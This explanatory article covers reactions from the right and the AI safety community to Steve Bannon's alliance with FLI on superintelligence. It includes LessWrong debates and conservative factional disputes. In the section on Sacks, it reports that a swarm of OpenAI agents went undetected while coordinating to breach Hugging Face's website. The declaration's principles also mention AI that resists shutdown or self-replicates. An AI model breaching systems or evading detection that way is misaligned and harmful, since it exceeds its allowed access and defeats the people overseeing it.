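# How the right and the AI safety community reacted to Steve Bannon's alliance on AI risk

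## What did Bannon sign, and who signed with him?

Steve Bannon is an American political strategist and broadcaster who was Donald Trump's chief White House strategist for seven months in 2017. Since 2019 he has hosted *War Room*, a political podcast and video show that runs for four hours every weekday. In October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. In March 2026 he signed a longer declaration on AI, which trade unions and progressive groups also signed. That September he joined Senator Bernie Sanders, a leader of the American left, at a Washington assembly for curbs on AI. Javaid and Huo (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* that the two men's policy proposals differed widely.

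The nonprofit Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised both documents and the assembly. Founded in 2014, it works on large-scale risks from technology, above all AI. Its early supporters included Elon Musk and the software investor Jaan Tallinn, according to Dastin's Reuters report *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*. FLI is part of the AI safety community, which consists of researchers, nonprofits, funders and forum writers who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI.

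Bannon comes from the populist right, the nationalist and anti-elite wing of Trump's movement. Its main rival for influence over Trump on AI is the tech right, the investors and executives allied with the president who want fast development and little regulation, such as David Sacks and Marc Andreessen. In January 2026, a reporter for The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, told Bannon on his show that three other conservative factions opposed Andreessen's: populists who fear for jobs and manufacturing, security hawks who fear Chinese influence, and a pro-family group alarmed by suicides linked to AI (*Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*).

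### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI released its statement on 22 October 2025, and O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, covered the launch for the Associated Press that day. The press release on FLI's website carries a later date, 27 March 2026. The operative text of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is one sentence of about 30 words. The signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until two conditions held: scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it.

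Both conditions must be met before the prohibition ends. The first puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence, since doubt among scientists is enough to keep the prohibition in force. Under the second, even unanimous approval from experts would not end the prohibition if the public still objected. Neither condition has a threshold, and the statement names no body to judge whether they are met or to enforce the prohibition. The policy writer Dean Ball and others attacked the statement for these omissions, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details later.

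The signers also described their demand in different ways. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that it only required adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". But FLI announced in its newsletter that thousands had signed "to Ban the Development of Superintelligence". The Trump administration has added to the confusion since September 2026 by using "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI.

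The list of signers was unusually broad. It included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice also signed. Signers from the right included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter. O'Brien described the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt by the organisers to appeal to Trump's movement while the White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who was then FLI's president, told O'Brien that earlier disputes had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds". Tegmark also wrote to the chief executives of the major American AI developers, but did not expect any of them to sign.

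Reported totals range from hundreds to tens of thousands because the counts come from different dates and cover different people. On launch day, AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*, relying on the Financial Times, put the number of public figures above 800. By that evening the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which invited anyone to sign, was advertising over 15,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000. FLI's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gives "almost 65,000" in its text despite the headline. In July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition. Most of the signatures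 therefore arrived within weeks of the launch.

FLI published a poll alongside the statement, and the results support the signers' position less strongly than FLI's summary suggests. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reported that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. That figure combines the 30% who wanted superhuman AI never to exist with the 34% who would accept it after proof of safety, according to *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* in Transformer, whose publisher receives FLI money. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He probably based this on the finding that only 5% supported unregulated development, but a person can want some regulation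 without wanting a prohibition.

### Bannon's reasons

FLI's press release quotes about a dozen supporters of the statement, but not Bannon, and he did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. The only sources for his reasons are therefore his broadcasts, speeches and interviews.

Bannon's point closest to the thinking of AI safety researchers is that nobody knows how badly things could go. He made it in September 2025 in his closing remarks at the National Conservatism Conference, an annual gathering of the nationalist right that AI safety writers later argued about. *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that AI "could have tremendous upsides" but "you're looking into a bottomless pit", with "a downside that nobody understands and nobody can articulate". The Washington Examiner's *Steve Bannon gives four recommendations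 to Trump at NatCon conference* lists China, Iran, Big Tech and tariffs as the themes of his advice to the president there.

Researchers such as Bengio agree that the danger is grave and the science immature, but they do try to describe the downside. In the press release, Bengio says harm could come from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, or from malicious use by people. Bannon's account is looser and covers more technologies. In The Harvard Salient's 2025 *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, he spoke of a "convergence to a singularity", meaning that AI, robotics, gene editing, quantum computing and chip design were all accelerating towards the same point. In AI safety writing, "singularity" more often refers to AI that improves itself until its progress is beyond human control.

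Bannon also distrusts the people in charge of AI, a view the researchers only partly share. Salon reported that on *War Room* in mid-2025 he called the builders of AI "the most irresponsible people" and said they were after eternal life, money and power. He named Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and "Dario", evidently Dario Amodei of Anthropic, among the "four horsemen of the apocalypse". Semafor's *MAGA commentator Steve Bannon predicts Republicans will hold the US House* reported that he was still attacking "out-of-control" AI companies in April 2026. Tegmark also wants the government to stop the companies, but he blames competition more than the executives' character. He told O'Brien that he empathised with the executives, whom he saw as stuck in a "race to the bottom" that none of them could leave on their own. His view implies that replacing them would not solve the problem, whereas Bannon's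 implies that better people might build the technology safely.

Bannon's third theme is work. On his podcast he called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" and said it could "crush the working class", according to AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns his agenda will 'crush the working class'*, which relayed an ABC News report. The Statement on Superintelligence also lists economic obsolescence among its concerns, but most of the researchers entered the field because of extinction and loss of control. The public's priorities are closer to Bannon's. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships (cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

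Bannon's religious objection is to transhumanism, the project of using technology to alter human beings or carry them past their biological limits, including death. He has called it a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, and Joe Allen, who covered technology for *War Room*, told Salon that Bannon means this more literally than Allen himself would. Some of the other signers share a moral objection of this kind. Moore, for example, called the creation of superintelligent machines "immoral" as well as dangerous. The technical case includes no such objection, so an AI safety researcher can reject Bannon's entirely and still sign the same sentence.

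Two further motives are political. Bannon predicted that Trump's support for AI would badly hurt Republicans in the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential election. Salon also pointed to his long struggle with Musk for influence over Trump, which may now include AI. His fear of the technology may still be sincere, but his commitment to the cause rests partly on considerations that an election or a falling-out could change, which is less true of someone like Hinton.

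### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The second document was developed more slowly and secretly. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), published in The Verge, reports that about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, and that none knew who else was coming until they entered the room. It dates the meeting to early January, but the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) gives the dates as 26 to 28 January. The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The guest list remains private, so it is not publicly known whether Bannon attended. Allen, by then a senior fellow at the advocacy group Humans First, did attend, and had also been to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. He was surprised by how quickly people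 agreed. Even the least popular position in the final text was approved by 94% of those present.

FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, called this "a very deliberate design choice" and told Nguyen that corporate views had come to dominate other conferences through sheer size and money. In 2017, by contrast, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind endorsed FLI's Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 guidelines for AI research. The 94% figure measures agreement among guests FLI chose, who did not include the people most likely to object.

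FLI released the declaration on 4 March 2026. NBC News reported in *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* that more than 40 organisations backed it at launch. The article's reporter held a fellowship from a journalism centre that FLI has helped to fund. The organisations included the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio signed again, and the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate Ralph Nader joined them. The online edition of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now lists 908 individual signers and 313 organisations. Although the industry was excluded from the drafting, the individual signers include Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead AI at Microsoft.

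The text contains 33 principles under five headings, and the whole of the 2025 statement survives as just one of them, "No Superintelligence Race". The others reach well beyond superintelligence, and many concern products already on the market:

- Powerful systems must have an off-switch, and developers must not design AI that can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
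- Chatbots must undergo safety testing before release, as drugs do, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. Companies must not exploit children's emotional attachment.
- AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work must carry a label, and no AI system may have legal personhood.
- AI companies must not receive government bailouts or exemptions from oversight. Developers bear legal liability for defects, and executives face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

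This breadth gave each member of the coalition its own reason to sign. A teachers' union could sign to protect children and a church to protect the family, whether or not either expected superintelligence soon. FLI's preamble even includes a secular version of Bannon's objection to transhumanism, condemning an "influential fringe" that favours "altering or replacing humanity itself".

The trade-off was a weaker commitment. The signers agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, and the text does not specify which law or agency would put any of them into effect. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' federation, helped with the drafting but missed the New Orleans meeting. She saw the statement of principles as a first step that unions, churches and political opponents could use to jointly press lawmakers.

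The declaration gives little space to work, the subject on which Bannon and the unions have most in common. Under one principle, AI's economic benefits should be "shared broadly", and under another, decisions about how AI transforms work should be democratic, but none mentions wages or collective bargaining. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the largest American union federation, endorsed the declaration's spirit and attached its own statement demanding stronger labour rights and a say for workers in the development of AI. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, another backer, had urged the right to join forces with unions at the same conference where Bannon spoke of the bottomless pit. In FLI's press release for the declaration, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), Toscano defended it as good for the family and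 the American worker.

Alan Minsky, who heads the Progressive Democrats of America and attended the meeting, told Nguyen that he foresaw no political opposition to the declaration from the left or the right. But Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House had already fiercely criticized FLI. They dismissed its work as "doomerism", the exaggerated fear of an AI catastrophe, and argued that it would slow innovation and hand the lead to China.

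## How did the tech right, the White House and other conservatives respond?

Bannon attacked the leaders of the tech right by name, but they rarely answered him directly. They mostly argued with Anthropic, the donors who fund AI safety groups, and people they dismissed as "doomers". Less powerful people and outlets responded to Bannon directly, including an AI entrepreneur writing in a conservative magazine and a right-wing publication that accused AI safety groups of exploiting his views.

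### Sacks against the "doomers"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors, did the most to shape this response. He advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency through the first year of Trump's second term. In mid-2025 he told Republicans on X that warnings of mass job losses from AI were part of an "influence operation". He blamed billionaires from effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing good by evidence and calculation whose donors funded much early AI safety work. Sacks was complaining about Barack Obama, who had shared one such warning on social media, though Bannon has given similar ones.

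In August 2025 Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post summarised in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. He argued that five American companies were competing closely, whereas doomers had expected one company's model to pull ahead and concentrate all power in a single system. Open-source models, he said, offered 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost. He expected the profits to be spread across many specialised applications rather than captured by a single superintelligence. He added that models could not set their own objectives, so people had to prompt them, check the output and repeat the process.

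This argument does not answer Bannon, whom Axios does not mention. Competition among five companies may prevent a monopoly, but it would still leave a handful of executives deciding the country's direction, which is what Bannon objects to. Later events also weakened the point about human checking. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents went undetected while they worked together to breach the website of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Shepard and Birnbaum's Bloomberg report, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (2026). Sacks had acknowledged that the situation could change.

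Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Eight days before its release, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company's interests. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

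Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, does not appear to have commented publicly on Bannon's signature, and neither do Sacks or Andreessen. Dean Ball criticised the statement but does not seem to have singled out Bannon. Andreessen did reply to the pope's appeal for caution with a mocking meme. Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* describes the meme, which likened the pope to a smug magazine interviewer.

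In November 2025 Sacks extended the charge from one company to a whole movement, claiming that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI, Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. The figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps groups that warn of AI catastrophe. She traced the money to a few donors, including Jaan Tallinn, an early supporter of FLI, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By far the largest was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the funding organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

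The evidence does not prove his conclusion. Weiss-Blatt's total includes efforts to study and reduce the risk as well as publicise it, and Open Philanthropy has paid for technical safety research. The gap between China and the United States could have many causes. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses rather than the existential risks that concern the donors. If the donors had manufactured public opinion, the public would probably share more of their concerns. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits.

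Roytburg's article does not mention Bannon, who fits the theory poorly. He is a nationalist broadcaster who attacks Silicon Valley billionaires and considers transhumanism blasphemous, so Silicon Valley philanthropy is unlikely to explain his concern about AI.

### Bannon's attack on Sacks

Bannon criticised Sacks over conflicts of interest, rather than the danger of AI, in a New York Times profile published on 30 November 2025. emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025), a post on a blog hostile to Sacks, describes the 3,000-word profile and the response to it. The Times questioned whether some of Sacks's decisions, such as sharing AI technology with the United Arab Emirates, served the country. Bannon told the newspaper that Sacks exemplified the ethical conflicts in an administration where "the tech bros are out of control". He said they were leading the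 White House down "the road to perdition".

Sacks replied on X with a complaint of about 1,500 words and a longer letter from defamation lawyers. According to the blog emptywheel, he was contesting the profile, not debating Bannon. Andreessen and other technology executives praised Sacks's public service. Emptywheel also speculated that Bannon might have been behind the profile, but its only evidence was that the profile quoted Bannon.

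The exchange therefore did nothing to settle whether superintelligence is dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Sacks returned to his usual opponents and equated calls for more safety with deliberately surrendering the AI race. He was not addressing Bannon, but the charge is awkward for Sacks because Bannon is a fierce critic of China.

### A direct reply from an AI entrepreneur

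Jon Stokes, the co-founder of a company that makes AI writing tools, interviewed Bannon in late December 2025 for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, an article in a conservative quarterly. Bannon told him that AI was "the central issue of our time" and that "We are summoning the demon". Stokes then worked through the populist case point by point:

- **Water:** Stokes called this issue "essentially fake" because data centres account for about 0.2% of American freshwater consumption. He conceded that the amount matters in places where water is scarce, and a national average cannot settle those cases.
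- **Electricity:** He took this more seriously, but estimated AI's share of American consumption at only about 0.8%. Household bills had been rising since well before ChatGPT.
- **Jobs:** He largely agreed with Bannon. His own company had stopped hiring junior programmers, and he thought jobs alone could make AI the main political issue of the next decade.
- **Superintelligence:** He does not believe in it. As a Christian he accepts that supernatural evil is real, but he compared the talk of demons to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire.

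Stokes accepted the part of Bannon's case that appeals to trade unions but rejected the part closest to the AI safety community. He also warned that the religious argument, combined with worries about jobs and bills, could be more politically powerful than the technology lobby expected.

### Trump and the "hoax"

The dispute reached the president in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

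*The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the hosts of *All-In* spent much of their next episode portraying the resulting alarm as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Sacks suggested that the resignation itself was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). They targeted Coxon and his supporters, and Basu's article does not mention Bannon.

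The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was not one of Trump's allies, was also suspicious. He argued that Coxon had belonged to the EA network before working at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the network helped with the timing and publicity of the resignation. But Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, also thought the fears behind the resignation were sincere. Coxon had left two months before his Anthropic shares vested. Coordination could explain why more than 100 million people read the resignation post within a day, but not why Anthropic's alignment lead agreed with it.

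Three days after the podcast episode, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang paused a live interview at the *All-In Summit* to take a call from Trump. The audience cheered as Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax". On 14 September Trump wrote on Truth Social, "I am the Hoax Buster", and compared the warnings to those about climate change (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). He also called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

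Shepard and Birnbaum describe Trump's posts as an attack on a push by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow their most advanced work. These reports do not present Bannon as the target. Dario Amodei had just promised in a 3,800-word essay to rein in Anthropic's development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk, both bitter rivals of the company, had quickly endorsed it. Any conspiracy would therefore have to include rival chief executives with a lot of money invested in AI.

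The White House defended its closeness to the industry. Its spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that Trump listened to "a variety of opinions" from experts. Desai said the president's "open line of communication with tech leaders" had widened America's technological lead, and he accused the Biden administration of castigating those leaders.

Desai explained why technology leaders have access to the president, but did not show that their critics have as much. Sacks had left his White House post but still co-chaired the president's science council, whose members included Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and another *All-In* host. Basu also reported that Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews of advanced models after Sacks and industry leaders objected. Some people at AI companies feared that warnings about catastrophe would be seen as anti-Trump politics. Bannon is a counterexample because he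 supports Trump and gives such warnings.

### Is the right-wing support manufactured?

*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published by the right-wing outlet The Dossier, argues that AI safety groups manufactured much of the movement's conservative side. An "astroturf" campaign is one that a hidden sponsor presents as a grassroots movement. The article's main target is Allen's group, Humans First, which holds town halls and campaigns for AI laws. It calls the group a "censorship vehicle" that the EA left built to get around conservatives' distrust. It describes Bannon as someone whose views the organisers exploited.

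According to The Dossier, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated Humans First in California while working at the Center for AI Safety, and incorporated a companion lobbying organisation two months later. The Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The Dossier also reported that the group's website did not name its founders, and that its early Instagram account consisted almost entirely of staff from EA-aligned organisations. Joe Allen of *War Room* was a co-founder, though the group later described him as a senior fellow.

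Humans First does not appear to have published a reply to The Dossier. But in March 2026 one of its organisers confirmed the central fact to Spitfire News, an independent newsletter. The organiser said that the Center for AI Safety had helped to set up Humans First, and that the group had since become independent. The group's website said it had applied for nonprofit status.

Its organisers came from both the left and the right. Allen had spent five years discussing transhumanism with Bannon on air. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump who helped organise the 6 January 2021 rally, directed its work with conservatives, and Alexander McCoy directed its work with the left. A Republican county official ran the Florida branch. At a town hall in Manhattan, three organisers with left-wing backgrounds spoke to more than 50 people while Allen sat in a back corner.

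The Dossier is right that a professional nonprofit with a large EA donor launched Humans First, which calls itself grassroots. But the $12 million went to the Center, and The Dossier identifies no grant to Humans First. Neither publication says how much the incubation cost or names the group's current funders. EA money may pay for much of the group's work, but The Dossier has not shown that it does, or that donors control the group's positions.

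The funding also does not show that the conservatives involved are insincere. The Dossier concedes that the scepticism of Bannon and Glenn Beck "might be fairly perceived as genuine" and says the organisers "harvested them". Recruiting people who already hold a view is ordinary political organising, so the stronger complaint is about disclosure. The Dossier also treats Bannon's promotion of Humans First on social media as suspicious, but it offers no evidence of payment, and his long association with Allen is a simpler explanation. Humans First cannot explain his first signature either, because he signed FLI's statement about four months before the group began posting on social media.

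The censorship charge has even less support, because The Dossier quotes no Humans First proposal to restrict political speech. The group did back a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission for children to have accounts with companion chatbots. Spitfire News, a left-wing critic of the group, objected that such laws could force adults to hand over identity documents to use the internet. That is a serious privacy problem, but it does not show a plan to censor conservatives.

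Some critics of the Center for AI Safety have the opposite suspicion, that it and similar groups are a "smokescreen" for the largest AI companies, according to Politico reporting cited by Spitfire News. The Center disputes this. Humans First doesn't fit that theory well, because it asks politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Three conservative camps

Conservatives were divided well before Trump's September posts. Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, an article in The American Conservative, identified three camps:

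- **Skeptics** are often religious or populist. They fear for jobs, families and local communities, and they distrust the concentration of power in a small elite. Nicastro cites Bannon's warnings of "technofeudalism" here, alongside politicians such as Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis.
- **Techno-optimists** want fast development. They include Sacks, Andreessen and Ball, and they hold the strongest position inside the administration.
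- **A large pro-business middle** lies between them and could still move either way.

The boundaries between these camps are loose. Nicastro quotes an adviser to Alliance for a Better Future when describing the Skeptics, but *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the group as an ally of the tech right. Rachel Bovard, a conservative policy advocate, shares Bannon's religious objection to transhumanism but told Stokes she welcomes AI as a tool. She did not want the technology investor Peter Thiel "at the head of my coalition" because he did not share her values. House Speaker Mike Johnson sounded like a member of the middle camp. He said Congress would "potentially" need to impose guardrails but rejected a moratorium because "We will lose the race".

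Other conservative writers also broke with the administration's approach without necessarily joining Bannon. Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, argued that Big Tech was in charge of Trump's coalition and had deceived social conservatives. Another essay in The American Conservative noted a backlash against the administration's AI policy among more than 60 Trump allies, but found both the boosters and the sceptics inadequate. After the September assembly, the same magazine published Day's *The Left Is Right About AI* (2026), which warned against letting polarisation prevent careful thought about AI.

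Nicastro thought public opinion might favour the Skeptics in the long run, since polls found that most Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. But he thought the Skeptics lacked a coherent positive programme, while the optimists had money, momentum and control of policy. He expected the country to keep moving in the optimists' direction.

### "Strange bedfellows"

When Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke at FLI's Washington assembly on 15 September 2026, much of the coverage focused on the pairing itself. Shepard and Birnbaum opened with the line that politics makes "strange bedfellows", and CBS News used a similar phrase in the title *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026). Barrett's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (2026) emphasised their agreement, but the headline of Spokane Public Radio's *Why Steve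 Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) emphasised Bannon's break with the president.

Sanders and Bannon have both built careers on attacking elites, which makes their pairing less strange. On stage, both objected to the power of a few technology billionaires. Sanders complained that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made almost all the decisions about AI. Bannon accused AI executives of wanting to keep the profits while the public bore the risks, through bailouts if necessary.

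The phrase also doesn't specify who would write and enforce the rules. Spitfire News had raised this problem in March, arguing that left-wing supporters of joint AI laws would have little say over how Trump's administration or Republican governors applied them. Sanders wanted Congress to act and planned a bill to ban superintelligence. He called Trump's ignorance of the issue "truly embarrassing". Bannon thought legislation would be too complicated and slow. He preferred executive action by Trump, and was asking for it one day after Trump had called the danger a hoax.

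## Does working with the populist right help or harm AI safety?

The AI safety community was arguing about allies like Bannon before he signed the Statement on Superintelligence. In September 2025, a month before the statement's release, a user of the forum LessWrong posted excerpts from The Verge's report on the National Conservatism Conference. The forum's members, many of whom call themselves rationalists, have discussed AI catastrophe since 2009. The excerpts included Bannon's remark about the bottomless pit, but the comments soon turned to whether the forum should work with people like the conference's speakers, and one of those speakers joined the discussion.

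### Access to Republicans

Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor and longtime LessWrong user, told the forum that the way to fight Sacks and Andreessen was through conservative influencers who already wanted AI regulation, a pause or treaties. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, while most AI safety advocates leaned left and, in his view, ignored potential allies on the right.

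*My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025) reports that about 1,200 people had registered, including many administration staff. The directors of national intelligence and of the White House budget office spoke there. Joe Allen interviewed Miller, who gave the talk, for *War Room*, and had recently interviewed Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), about the risk of extinction. Bannon's programme was therefore interviewing some of the field's most pessimistic people before he signed.

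Other advocates had already met with Republican policymakers. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, an earlier forum post, reported that these policymakers became "notably more engaged" once they understood the technology, and it called for more "genuine conservatives" to explain it to them. This is the advocates' own impression of their meetings, and policymakers who show interest may still vote with the industry. One LessWrong commenter doubted that national conservatives had much power to offer, citing their disputes with other Republicans over strikes on Iran and visas for skilled workers.

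In his speech, "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything", Miller tried to make the case against superintelligence in conservative terms. He put the chance of human extinction at well over 50%, but spent most of the speech on what would happen if humanity survived, because he had found that many people thought extinction too speculative or distant. He said that AI tutors would teach children the values of the Bay Area, that AI workers would be like immigrants who took every job and never assimilated, and that AI companions would put young people off marriage. Superintelligence itself, he said, would be a false god. He answered the objection that China would build it first by arguing that the United States and China were racing off a cliff, so each would gain by stopping. He called for a global shutdown and a campaign to stigmatise AI developers as evil.

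The commenter Kaj_Sotala expected to approve of the speech, but thought it demonised much of the AI safety community along with the companies. Miller named rationalists among the followers of a "millenarian cult" of superintelligence. Kaj_Sotala feared that listeners would discount the people who had done the most work on technical safety and governance. Miller replied that stigma was "the main lever of social power that we have", and that he saw no prospect of technical safety work slowing the companies down.

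The speech also drew a factual challenge on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' equivalent of LessWrong. The commenter Arepo, a sceptic about extinction risk, was glad that Miller had spoken but disputed his claim to the conference that people who know more about AI think doom is more likely. Miller narrowed the claim to people who know more about AI *safety*. Even the narrower claim may reverse cause and effect, since people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to study AI safety.

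### How much do the two sides agree on?

Another LessWrong user, ChristianKl, pointed out that Miller already belonged to the AI safety community and so was not typical of Trump's movement. Miller's speech shows that a safety advocate can get a hearing at a nationalist conference, but it is poor evidence of what the audience believed. The other speakers are better evidence, and The Verge found that nearly all of them were deeply suspicious of the technology industry.

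Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Miller had broken the norms of reasonable discussion too often, especially on Twitter, to count as a member in good standing. Miller answered that Twitter is for influence and persuasion, which AI safety advocates need. Another commenter warned that conservatives might be reading the thread to decide whether they wanted such allies, and that they had more leverage to set the terms.

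In a longer dispute, commenters compared conservatives with the "fairness and bias" camp, the researchers and activists who work on harms such as discriminatory algorithms. One commenter listed 11 complaints from the conference, including mass unemployment, addiction to AI, damage to families and rule by an unaccountable Silicon Valley elite. The commenter thought conservatives were the more promising partners because they opposed this elite, opposed sacrificing everything to beat China, and had more power.

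An opponent replied that almost none of the 11 complaints concerned AI safety. The exceptions were opposition to arms-race rhetoric and to Silicon Valley's market power, and Democrats and the fairness camp already shared both positions. The opponent added that the fairness camp might also back technical safety research. Conservatives could break ties in individual campaigns, the opponent argued, but nationalists who wanted to leave the United Nations were unlikely to push for joint controls with China on computing power.

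Habryka appears to have written the reply that none of this mattered compared with not building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. The choice of allies depends on this point. If someone only wants development to stop, an ally's reasons hardly matter, and the ally's distrust of safety researchers does little harm. But someone who expects to need years of research and a treaty with China may find an ally who despises both a liability.

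### Would these allies follow Trump?

The pseudonymous commenter dr_s raised two further objections. The first was that an alliance with Trump's movement could mean condoning conduct by the administration that dr_s considered illegal. But dr_s was willing to set this aside if human survival was at stake, and gave more weight to the second objection, that the movement was unreliable. Its members, dr_s argued, were loyal to Trump above any principle, which gave the alliance "a single point of failure". If Trump came out in favor of AI, many of the allies would abandon it, and a politically friendly AI that preached "reactionary gospel" would satisfy most of the rest. In dr_s's view, the Catholic Church would be a steadier partner.

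Miller asked how many Trump supporters dr_s had talked to about AI. dr_s replied that the judgement was based on the quotations in The Verge and the movement's past behaviour, and neither Miller nor dr_s offered data.

Trump was already promoting AI when dr_s wrote. The Verge noted that his backing for Stargate, an enormous data-centre project, had not swayed the conference's speakers. A chatbot friendly to their politics would not answer most of their complaints either. It might settle Miller's worry about what AI tutors would teach, but it would not bring back jobs, and Bannon's religious objection to transhumanism does not depend on a model's politics.

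Bannon's record since then also counts against the prediction. In December 2025 he warned that Trump's fast, lightly regulated expansion of AI was a trap, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025). On 14 September 2026, the day Trump called himself the "Hoax Buster", Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bannon would appear with Sanders and Jacob Coxon. Bannon spoke as planned the next day.

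Bannon alone is still weak evidence about the movement. dr_s had conceded that some individuals would "stick by their guns", and Bannon was always likely to be one of them. He has his own daily audience, holds no office from which Trump could dismiss him, and had spent a year committing himself in public. Reporters are also more likely to cover a Trump ally who defies the president than a supporter who quietly drops the subject.

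In May 2026, Bannon was one of more than 60 self-described America First leaders who sent the White House a letter asking for mandatory vetting of the most powerful AI systems. More than 30 pastors signed it, according to The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026). The letter came four months before Trump's "hoax" posts, so a fair test of dr_s's prediction would track the same signers after those posts, along with Republican voters and members of Congress.

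Bannon has been steady, but his plan still fails if Trump says no. The letter asked for an executive order, and in September Bannon still preferred executive action.

### Is breadth a strength?

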